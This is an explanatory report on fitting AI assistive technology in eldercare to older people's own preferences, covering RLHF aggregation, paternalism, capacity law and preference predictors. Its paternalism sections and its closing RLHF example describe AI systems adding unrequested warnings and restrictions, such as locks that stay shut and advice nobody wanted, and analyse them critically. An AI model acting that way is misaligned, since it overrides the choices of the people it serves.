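# Value-aligned assistive technology in eldercare: respecting preferences about communication, mobility and daily life

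## What value-aligned assistive technology is

Assistive technology is any device or program that helps a person do something that age, illness or disability has made difficult. It includes walking sticks, hearing aids and a growing group of products that use artificial intelligence. Langmann (2025), in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home*, a review of 23 publications, calls the AI products intelligent assistive technology and includes smartwatches, fall detectors, wheelchairs with built-in sensors, voice assistants and robots that clean or soothe. Such a product is value-aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the people it serves, which in eldercare means above all the older person receiving help.

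Daily help involves choices on which sensible adults disagree, such as when to get up, how much to talk at breakfast, or whether using the stairs is worth the risk. It also concerns many people. *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults* (Thera, Ben Charif and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the world's population over 65 will grow from 703 million in 2019 to 1.5 billion in 2050.

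Liu (2023) gave an early statement of the idea in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, an essay on how one method of training AI might change society. Liu listed eldercare among the method's possible uses, along with customer service, online education and clinical decision support, and briefly suggested that value-aligned technologies "could better accommodate individual preferences" about communication, mobility and living habits. Liu ran no experiment and described no device, so the proposal was untested. The essay also named several obstacles: human raters disagree with each other, a ranking of two answers carries little information, and much depends on whose values a system learns.

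### Many raters, one user

Liu had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce the behaviour human raters prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to write down. For example, most people can pick the more tactful of two replies, even though nobody can list every rule that makes a reply tactful.

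Training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Suppose a man tells it that he does not feel like going to his exercise class. The model produces two replies, one that encourages him to go and one that accepts his decision and asks what he would rather do. A rater marks the better reply, and other raters do the same for thousands of other prompts. Developers then use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score a new reply and expresses this as a single number. Next, the main model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to a statistical overview that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually keep the main model close to its starting point during this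 adjustment, and some newer methods drop the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons.

RLHF is now one component of a longer process that Lambert calls post-training. Other components teach a model the format of instructions or reward it for answers that a computer can check. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly contributes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. This matters for an assistant in an older person's home, since tone and tact are much of what people like or dislike about being helped.

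The man who wants to skip his class had no part in this process. The reward model predicts how the raters would judge a reply to him, and he may disagree with them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves a hypothetical average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled ratings will lean towards directness with everyone. The problem grows with the number of traits. If three such traits each split 60 to 40 independently, only about 22 per cent of people would be in the majority on all three. This is a position paper and its percentages are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies wherever preferences are divided.

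Personalisation means fitting a system to one person, and it can happen after the general training is complete. Gârbacea describes several methods, in which a developer can add the user's stated preferences to the text the model receives before it answers, train a small set of extra parameters for that user, or split the reward into a part shared by all users and a part specific to one. The general training is still needed because a single care home resident could never supply enough comparisons to teach a model good conversation from nothing. Gârbacea would also keep common safety limits in place for all users. The practical arrangement is therefore a general model with adjustments for each person, and a family that buys a product advertised as "trained on human feedback" has learned only about the general model.

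Personalisation does not require RLHF. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a powered leg brace, or exoskeleton, made by a company in Anhui province. According to the company's marketing director, it adds force when the wearer lifts a leg and reduces it when the wearer stops. The brace adapts to the wearer's movements, but these are a poor guide to what the wearer wants. A woman who struggles to lift her leg may want more help, or she may want the exercise.

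### The systems in use

Robots draw most of the attention. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots talk with residents, play Chinese chess, lead tai chi, deliver small items and fold clothes. Private homes are harder for robots. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one household with a robot, but according to its summary, helpful, lifelike home robots are still mostly a pipe dream.

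Some assistive technology monitors people unobtrusively. Xinhua reports that sensors and smoke detectors in one district of the Chinese city of Hefei monitor more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older, and that a community worker receives an alert if a resident's door has not moved for over 24 hours. Mobility aids include smart canes, exoskeletons, and wheelchairs and robot arms that combine the user's commands with the machine's own, which is known as shared autonomy. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) aids let people with speech impairments type or select words for a synthetic voice to speak. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa take spoken requests, which suits people who find a keyboard difficult. General chatbots, though not designed specifically for older people, now perform some of the same functions.

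Research covers these kinds of technology unevenly. Thera and colleagues found 29 studies of how people aged 65 and over respond to AI-based assistive technology. Seventeen were about social and assistive robots, while voice assistants and mobility devices had one study each. Participants generally viewed a technology favourably when they found it useful, easy to use and suited to their needs, but few used it. Thera and colleagues attribute this gap to a combination of causes, including cost, stigma, technical problems and fear of losing human contact, so low use alone is not evidence that a device did not suit what people wanted.

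### Autonomy and independence

Autonomy means making one's own decisions, and independence means managing without help. Manufacturers commonly promise both as if they were the same. A woman whose hands have become too stiff for buttons is no longer independent in dressing, and a care worker dresses her each morning. She keeps her autonomy because she still decides what to wear, including the red cardigan her daughter dislikes. Her neighbour can still dress himself, but he has lost much of his choice because his son has cleared the wardrobe of everything except tracksuits, which are easy to wash.

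Disabled people have made this point for decades. In *General comment No. 5* (2017), an official interpretation of the disability convention, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines independent living as having the means to exercise choice and control over one's life. It rejects the view that independent living means only being able to carry out daily activities by oneself. Its examples are domestic choices about clothing, daily routine, going to bed late, and having a tablecloth and candles on the table. Several writers in Langmann's review similarly argued, on ethical grounds, that needing help does not mean lacking autonomy and that people can direct their own lives while depending on others.

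The terms in this literature are easy to confuse because sources define autonomy and independence differently. This report uses "autonomy" for what the UN committee calls independence. Thera and colleagues define loss of autonomy as a loss of physical, sensory or mental function that restricts activities, which is closer to independence as defined above. A product that "supports autonomy" in their sense might help a man wash without a carer but still give him no say over when he washes.

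Older people tend to want both to do things without help and to make their own decisions, and they call both "independence". For *AI and Independence Among Older Adults* (2026), AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, had 19 participants keep a three-day online diary about AI and interviewed 12 of them at length. Mark, from the group aged 50 to 64, described independence as looking after himself without anyone's physical support and making his own financial and health decisions. He added, "You might have a support system, but you are the driver." Jeff, from the group aged 65 to 79, spoke of getting into his car and going wherever he liked. The researchers' summary also includes mental sharpness, because participants tied independence to feeling capable of good decisions.

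Participants also worried about too much help. Albert, another of the younger group, feared that he would come to rely on AI for cooking, shopping and exercise until he was "at its mercy". Charles, who is over 80, did not want a computer to control his home, although he had happily used AI to prepare questions for a heat pump installer and to compare the bids. Yet participants also wanted technology that acts before they ask, for instance after a fall, when they may be unable to call anyone. AARP reconciles these wishes by having the user decide in advance who receives an alert, what information it includes and when to escalate it, so that the technology can act alone on the user's instructions.

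Nineteen diary-keepers cannot represent older people in general. All of them were able to keep an online diary, and the remarks about the driver and about being at AI's mercy came from people under 65, who may be imagining frailty more than reporting it. AARP also has an interest in the market, since it runs a network of start-ups and investors in technology for ageing. Its broader figure, that 53 per cent of adults are extremely or very concerned about keeping their independence as they age, comes from a separate survey published in 2022. The interviews are most useful for showing people's views in their own words. The participants agree with the UN committee on one point, that help is tolerable, even welcome, as long as the person who receives it stays in charge.

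### Paternalism

Philosophers call help that takes charge "paternalism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, happens without that person's consent, and is done only because of a belief that the person will be better off. An interference can lack consent even if the person never refused it, because they may not know about it.

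Under these conditions, a motion sensor in a woman's bathroom is not paternalistic if she asked for it after a fall, however closely it monitors her, but it very probably is if her son installed it without asking, purely for her safety. Mixed cases are common. Langmann reports that relatives often press older people to accept such devices to ease their own minds, and that they may mistake passivity for agreement. Insofar as the son is easing his own worry, the third condition fails and the word "paternalism" no longer quite fits, though his mother has no less reason to object.

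Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, whom nobody present can warn because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until it was clear whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter, gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's version, in which soft paternalism interferes with substantially nonvoluntary choices and hard paternalism interferes with voluntary choices that mainly concern the chooser. The chapter criticises Feinberg's account and considers other places to draw the line, so the boundary is not settled.

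An electronic front-door lock can illustrate the difference between soft and hard paternalism. A man of 84 sets out for a walk at six in the morning, when the path is covered in ice. A spoken warning leaves him free to go. A lock that stays shut until he has heard and answered the warning is soft paternalism. A lock that stays shut even after he answers that he knows about the ice, has put on his spikes and wants to see the sunrise is hard paternalism. The engineering is nearly identical in the last two cases, but they differ in whether his choice is informed and voluntary. That depends on his decision-making capacity (his ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision at this particular time), which a lock cannot easily assess.

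How readily people accept such interference depends on the age of the person being monitored. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Paternalistic AI*, a blog post on aged care, asks readers to imagine being thirty and taking a long bath after work. Sensors alert the family because the bath has lasted longer than usual. After a glass of wine, a smartwatch message advises the bather to put the bottle back and go to bed, or else family and physician will be told. Most readers would find this intolerable, and the post asks what they would think if the bather were eighty. Its author and two colleagues argue that stereotypes of older people as likeable but forgetful and fragile enter AI systems through designers' beliefs and through data. RLHF can introduce them through data. If raters think that an eighty-year-old shouldn't drink wine, a reward model trained on their choices will score the warning highly.

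The wine example also raises the question of whose goal the interference serves, which the soft and hard labels do not answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes correcting a person's means from overruling their ends. Suppose the bather has told the assistant that she wants to sleep through the night, but she does not know that wine disturbs her sleep. Telling her so corrects a mistake about means. If she knows and still prefers the wine, pressing her to stop puts a longer or healthier life ahead of the evening she has chosen, and the system is acting on somebody else's values.

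## Deciding whose preferences the system should follow

Before a designer can fit an assistant to someone's preferences, somebody has to decide whose preferences count. Often this happens by accident. For example, a son might buy a tablet with a built-in companion, open the account in his own name and choose the settings for bedtimes, reminders and alerts. His mother, who will live with the tablet, chooses none of them. Any later improvement in personalization then fits the tablet more closely to the son's preferences instead of hers.

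### What each party wants

Older people and those who look after them see the same products differently. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 55 and over and 1,005 who help an older relative, friend or neighbour. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports how many in each group would feel comfortable using each of four hypothetical products. Each respondent rated two, assigned at random.

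| Imaginary product | Older adults | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Pill dispenser that alerts a caregiver to missed doses | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| Savings app that uses prescription, shopping and location data | 31.6% | 45.5% |
| AI money manager that flags unusual spending | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| AI companion with a camera through which caregivers can look in | 28.5% | 43.9% |

Caregivers were more comfortable with all four than the older people were, and the gap was widest for the companion. Wrigley attributes this to the camera, which is plausible. But the companion also answered calls automatically and set daily routines, and the survey did not vary these features one at a time. The caregivers were not looking after the older people surveyed, so the figures cannot show how often an older person and their own caregiver would disagree.

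Of the older adults, 68.8 per cent said they shared no logins with helpers, while 65 per cent of the caregivers held at least some logins for the person they helped. Wrigley calls this a paradox, though part of it may come from comparing different people, since the average older respondent was 68 and may have needed little help. Still, a caregiver with the password can change settings and accept terms without the older person seeing, and a system that treats whoever is logged in as the user will sometimes follow the caregiver's preferences instead of the older person's.

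Two of Wrigley's other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Wrigley reports that about 79 per cent of older adults reject the idea of a caregiver consenting for them, but the published question was only whether a caregiver had ever done so. Wrigley also reports that, according to 74.6 per cent of caregivers, older people never ask to reverse monitoring once it is in place, but the question was about withdrawing consent to data sharing on a device or app. Caregivers may not know the answer, and older people who don't ask may be content or resigned.

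Staff, payers and developers also have their own aims. For *The Ways in Which Stakeholders Make Decisions About AI and Novel Technologies* (2026), Zhang, Cudjoe and colleagues interviewed 49 Americans: 15 older adults or care partners, 15 clinicians, eight leaders of health systems or insurers, five investors and six developers. All the groups cared about cost, value and usability, but they defined these differently. Older people meant the price they would pay themselves and whether someone with slow fingers and poor eyesight could use the product. Clinicians also wanted something that would not add to their work. Insurers and health-system leaders compared the cost of buying and staffing a technology with the savings from better health, and favoured technologies that addressed common or expensive problems. One of them had refused a product until it worked inside the electronic health record.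 Investors wanted to know whether a product would make money.

These aims affect which preferences a product can serve. If an insurer pays for an assistant to reduce hospital admissions, its developer has good reason to improve medication reminders and little reason to help a woman see her sister on Tuesdays. One older participant complained of "solutions in search of a problem", and a developer agreed that most engineers start from a technique they already have. Zhang and colleagues add that an AI product's users can change after its release, which makes it harder to tell whose needs it was built for.

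Insurance cover for a product does not guarantee that people will welcome it. In the Future of Privacy Forum's surveys, the prospect of cover raised interest by 0.68 points among people who trusted a product's privacy, but by only 0.30 points among those who did not.

Neither piece of research includes care assistants, who do much of the washing and dressing. Wrigley's caregivers were helping someone in their personal lives, and the clinicians were doctors, nurses, pharmacists, therapists and a dentist. Care assistants' interests can limit what an older person may ask for. A care assistant may object to being filmed at work or refuse to lift someone unsafely, just as an insurer may decline to fund a device. These are legitimate limits on the help available, but a system should not record them as the older person's preferences.

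### What the system may tell relatives

Relatives often want information, and many tools for coordinating care supply it through shared calendars and status updates. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that older people may not want this information shared. The researchers interviewed ten pairs in the United States three times over about three weeks. Each pair consisted of an older person and someone who helped them. The older participants were aged 64 to 86, came from poorer backgrounds and described themselves as having early cognitive decline. Half the helpers were friends or neighbours, and only one was an adult child.

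Many of the older people hid their needs from their children. One 86-year-old woman used a powered wheelchair and needed help dressing because of a catheter. She left her front door unlocked so that a neighbour, or sometimes another friend, could come in each morning and help her put on her trousers. She hid this from her son, who worked full time and had three children of college age, because she did not want to depend on him. He would have found out within a day if her care had been recorded in a log shared with him.

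Helpers kept secrets too. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his phone alarms and calendar entries while his wife mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things. She let him keep the job of managing the home and quietly did whatever he forgot.

The secrecy put participants at risk. The researchers saw rooms with only narrow paths between piles of belongings, and heard about skipped meals, postponed baths and cancelled medical appointments. Participants feared having to move, but a fall in one of those rooms could have forced them to. Lee and colleagues suspect that some were in denial, although the participants presented themselves as satisfied and in charge.

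Lee and colleagues conclude that an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks and contact people by itself) should not be designed to assume that full transparency is good for the older person. Early on, it might tell a nearby friend only about a small task that needs doing, and later send distant family a brief summary. They also suggest that an agent could detect neglected tasks before they become dangerous, though doing so would mean collecting the information participants tried to control. These are still proposals, since the team built no agent and deliberately did not ask participants to imagine one.

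Lee and colleagues summarise earlier research by some of the same team, in which older adults expected an agent to support their autonomy at first and gradually align itself with a family caregiver as they declined. Somebody then has to decide when the agent should shift towards the caregiver's preferences. The older person can do this in advance by naming who may learn what, and which event, such as a second fall, would allow more people to be told. AARP proposes a similar approach for fall alerts. The assistant can also keep information private without lying. If a son asks who helps his mother dress, it can tell him to ask her.

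### When the person can decide

How much authority an older person's preferences carry depends on their capacity to make the particular decision at the time. A woman with moderate dementia may be unable to weigh up the sale of her house but able to choose between a bath and a shower. She may also handle both decisions better in the morning than in the evening.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires everyone to presume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Age or appearance alone cannot establish a lack of capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. For example, a man who thinks about the afternoon concert at lunch and decides to skip it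 has made a decision, even if he has forgotten doing so by teatime.

Under the Act, an unwise choice also does not by itself prove incapacity. For example, an older man with diabetes may understand what sugar does to him and still take a second slice of cake. His daughter and doctor may think this foolish, but a younger man with diabetes would be free to make the same choice. A run of dangerous choices that are out of character could be a reason to assess his capacity, and the assessor would then have to examine how he reaches the decision.

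This rules out a single "dementia" entry in the user's profile that gives a relative control of every setting, and software that treats disagreement with medical advice as a symptom. While the baker has capacity, his daughter may argue with him about a setting or a reminder he refuses, but she may not overrule him through the settings menu. Even if he has signed a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare that authorises her to decide for him, she can use it only for decisions he lacks the capacity to make.

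### When the person can decide with support

Many people can make a decision if someone helps them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires governments to provide access to the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that others have to recognise. Under Article 12, a person keeps that standing even if their mental capacity, meaning their ability to make decisions, has declined.

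Support with making decisions can be very ordinary. A woman who has had a stroke cannot follow a spoken list of six lunches, so her care worker shows her photographs of two dishes, waits for her to point to one, and then shows her that dish alongside a third. An AI assistant could do the same at her pace and repeat the choices as often as she liked. It could also steer her choice. If the kitchen has too much fish and the assistant always shows the fish first, with the most appetising photograph, she will probably eat more of it.

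Article 12 calls for safeguards so that support respects the person's will and preferences and is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. An insurer that supplies an assistant and wants to reduce costs has such a conflict, as does a son who configures one and wants fewer phone calls. These assistants can still be used, but someone without the same stake should check how they present the options.

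Lawyers and governments disagree about how far Article 12 goes. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued in its *General comment No. 1* (2014) that governments must replace systems that let one person decide for another with systems that support people in making their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to reveal what someone wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than on their "best interests". English law keeps the best-interests standard for people who lack capacity, but requires that they first be given all practicable help to make the decision themselves.

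Critics of the committee reply that someone in late dementia may have no discernible will on a question, and that any "interpretation" is then the interpreter's own decision. This objection is serious for choices such as major surgery but weaker in daily life, where people who speak very little often still show whether they like a food.

### When the person can no longer say

If a person cannot make a decision even with help, somebody else has to make it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) describes two widely recognised standards. Substituted judgement means choosing as the person would have chosen, and the best-interests standard means choosing whatever most promotes their overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the person would have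 decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity and the moral claim that the answer should settle the matter.

Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. In imaginary medical situations, surrogates correctly predicted the treatment the patient wanted 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

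Agreement in scenarios involving cognitive impairment is similar on average but varies widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. Two small studies listed there suggest more strongly than the 2006 review that conversation helps. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Perhaps surrogates learn more from a guided conversation than from a passing remark about "not wanting tubes".

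Couples also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had taken part in the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Yet 41.8 per cent were wrong about whether their partner considered it important to choose where to die, and 27.6 per cent were wrong about how important their partner found feeling useful to others. Only 7.5 per cent were wrong about living without pain, which is easy to guess because nearly everyone wants it. Confident respondents were somewhat more accurate but still made many mistakes.

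One source of error is the surrogate's own point of view. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own wishes. For example, a daughter who fears falls may sincerely report that her father would want a stairgate when he would not.

All these studies concern serious illness or the end of life. A husband of fifty years may well know more about what his wife likes for breakfast than about her views on resuscitation, but the studies did not test whether relatives judge everyday preferences better. A care home setting up an assistant can reasonably start with a relative's account, which staff should correct as they see how the resident responds.

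### Predicting a choice with AI

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to improve on relatives' guesses, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts. They suggested surveying many people about imaginary medical situations, recording characteristics such as age, education and religion, and using the correlations between those characteristics and people's answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) restates the common objection that decisions for a patient should reflect the patient's own values, not those of people of the same age or race.

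The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is meant to answer that objection. It would be a large language model trained further on material by or about one person, such as social media posts. A surrogate could then ask the model which treatment that person would probably have chosen. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea, which several of them had proposed earlier. They hope it would predict choices more accurately than relatives do and relieve surrogates of some of the strain of deciding alone. They acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design.

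The closest test so far used survey answers instead of private writing. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) tried to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to appear in health records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. They divided the data into five parts and tested each model on people it had not been trained on. All three models predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

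In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample from the same Swiss survey, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. The comparison is approximate because the samples differ, but it suggests that the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than this simple baseline. Being more accurate than partners is still useful, since doctors usually ask them.

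Language models have had mixed results in predicting people's preferences. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model supplied with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values almost as reliably as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could choose as a particular person would after seeing 20 of that person's choices between two patients who needed a transplant, described by age, number of dependent children and drinking habits. The models did not reliably learn the person's preferences, and simple statistical models fitted to the choices did better. Choosing who should receive a kidney differs from predicting someone's wishes for their own care, but the experiment shows that a model given examples of a person's choices may still fail to learn that person's preferences.

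A model that accurately learns people's stated wishes will also reproduce those that rest on false beliefs. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* (2024), based on 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over, links wanting resuscitation to overestimating how many people survive it. Wishes also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

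Earp and colleagues explain that a P4 would be difficult to check, because a patient who has lost capacity cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Researchers can instead test predictors on people who still have capacity, using hypothetical situations. Predictions about everyday life are easier to check, because staff can offer the predicted lunch and see whether the resident eats it.

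Surrogates are interested in such tools but want to stay in control of them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had experience deciding for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea, and the other five said they would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Participants also worried that someone might use a predictor to deny expensive care, which is a reasonable concern if the organisation running it also pays for the care.

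The most promising use of a P4 may be before a person loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive, a record of someone's wishes for when they can no longer decide, while that person can still correct it. A care home could do the same with daily routines by asking new residents to read and amend a draft profile. The prediction would then prompt a conversation in which residents could point out errors.

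### Earlier wishes and present ones

Even if a system could predict a person's preferences perfectly, the moral question of which ones it should follow would remain. A person with dementia may now want something that she firmly rejected when she was well, and philosophers disagree about which wish should prevail.

Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the wishes a person had before developing dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels and include comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes a life good, such as staying true to a religion or being a loyal friend. Dementia can destroy the ability to think about critical interests, but in Dworkin's view a life can still go better or worse by those standards. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, and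 imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. He argued that respecting her autonomy meant following the document, though he allowed that there might be other reasons not to.

Rebecca Dresser defended the interests of the person as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that people who write instructions for their future care cannot know what living with dementia will be like, and may expect it to be worse than it is. She also doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed. Margo could still enjoy her days, and Dresser thought it wrong to sacrifice that enjoyment to values that no longer meant anything to her.

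Their disagreement was about life and death, but the same issue can arise over lunch in a care home. For example, an 83-year-old resident might have given up meat at twenty because she believed that killing animals was wrong. She now has dementia, and a tablet in the dining room lists her as vegetarian. At lunch she sees her neighbour's sausages and asks for some.

On Dworkin's account, her vegetarianism was a critical interest. Eating the sausages would betray a conviction she had lived by for six decades, even if she enjoyed them. But his answer depends on her reasons. If she had avoided meat because she disliked the taste, the interest would have been experiential and would have changed when her taste did. A profile that records only the word "vegetarian" does not contain enough information to apply his theory.

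Dresser's approach favours serving the sausages, because the woman would enjoy them, a refusal might upset her, and she may no longer be troubled by where they came from. But one request at lunch would then outweigh sixty years of conviction, even if she had once begged her family never to give her meat, whatever she said later.

Staff can learn more before choosing between the two. They can tell her plainly that the sausages are pork. If she pushes the plate away, the conviction is still among her present interests, and both philosophers would have reason to respect it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska similarly argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things and do not merely crave them. Staff can also offer a vegetarian sausage, described honestly, in case she just wants what her neighbour is having, and see whether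 she asks for pork again on other days.

If she keeps asking for the pork, knows what it is and is untroubled, Dresser has the better case, at least about lunch. "I don't eat meat" described how the woman lived and was not an instruction for what to do if she developed dementia, and repeatedly refusing her would cause distress now. A clear earlier instruction to keep her vegetarian even if she forgot why would shift the balance considerably. English law requires anyone deciding in her best interests to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, but it does not settle the question by formula.

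The tablet's design can settle this question without anyone noticing. A P4 trained on her old letters would very likely predict "no meat", in line with Dworkin's view, while a system that learned from her recent requests would start ordering sausages, in line with Dresser's. A better design would pass the request to a member of staff, with the earlier rule, the reason for it and a note of her recent requests.

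### Choices limited by money and policy

Gallistl, Berridge and colleagues (2025), in *The AI-aging-enterprise*, object that research on ageing and AI concentrates on individual choice and neglects the income, policies and commercial interests that determine which choices exist. They borrow the term "microfication" for attending to immediate personal questions while losing sight of the wider conditions behind them. For instance, a resident's formal agreement to a monitoring system means little if the home has cut the night staff and offers no other way to call for help.

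Gallistl and colleagues support the objection with cases from American health insurance. According to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, a subsidiary of the country's largest health insurer required employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within one per cent of the length an algorithm projected. Even with a well-personalised assistant, such a patient could have had no say over when she went home. Gallistl and colleagues also argue that spending on AI can divert attention from understaffing, and that care homes may need extra staff to make the technology work.

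The objection matters because a system that learns from behaviour can mistake a shortage of help for a preference. If residents go to bed at seven because only one care worker covers the evening shift, a system that learns their routines will infer that they like early nights. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed skipped meals and put off bathing, partly to avoid burdening their helpers, and a system that learned from their habits would have inferred that they disliked bathing.

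Gallistl and colleagues acknowledge the standard criticism that their own tradition has emphasised social structures so heavily that it overlooks older people's ability to act. They propose to account for both through relational autonomy, the idea that a person's control over her life depends on her relationships and the institutions around her.

Even in an understaffed home, it matters to a resident whether anyone asks when she wants to go to bed. Asking can also expose the shortage, provided that the system records what she wanted separately from what she got. An entry might show that she wanted to stay up until ten but went to bed at seven because nobody was free. Forty such entries would give a manager, an inspector or a residents' committee evidence that the home needs another evening worker. But if the home has already spent the money for that worker on tablets, it made the most important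 choice before asking any of the residents.

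## Choosing a model trained on other people's feedback

A small company that makes a talking assistant for care homes usually licenses or downloads a general language model from a larger developer, then adds its own instructions, a voice and a screen. Earlier training has already shaped how long the model's answers are, how often it adds a warning, and how its tone changes when someone mentions being 84. Much of this shaping comes from RLHF, in which raters compare possible answers. Where researchers have published the raters' ages, very few were over 65.

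### How votes become behaviour

Suppose a resident asks how long it takes to walk to the lake. Reply A gives the time, 25 minutes, and advises him to take a phone and wear sturdy shoes. Reply B gives only the time. To turn raters' choices between such replies into scores, developers normally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give its standard form. Each reply has a reward, r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

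P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in A's favour makes it 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 makes it 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

A reward model's scores mean little at first. For each comparison in the dataset, the training program calculates the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. It then adjusts the model to make all the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible.

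Training on human preferences treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of which reply is better. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the replies and a label for the one the rater preferred. A developer with only this data cannot tell whether a rater was 25 or 85. If a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old prefer different replies, training treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared preference.

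An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a minority. A hundred raters compare the two replies about the lake. Five are old, and four of them prefer B, the plain answer. Of the other 95, 76 prefer A and 19 prefer B. In total, 77 choose A and 23 choose B. The formula gives a probability of 77 per cent when the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 77/23, or about 1.21.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. In the exact solution, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model began by giving A and B equally often, and β is 0.5. Because A's reward is 1.21 higher than B's, the odds of A over B become e^(1.21/0.5), or about 11 to 1. The model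 therefore adds the safety advice about 92 per cent of the time, although 80 per cent of the older raters wanted the answer without it.

The older raters lost out twice. Their four votes counted for little when pooled with 96 others, and training then turned a 77 per cent majority for A into a model that gives A 92 per cent of the time. The size of the second effect depends on the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1, the model would give A 77 per cent of the time, matching the vote. At 0.1, it would give the plain answer less than once in 100,000 replies.

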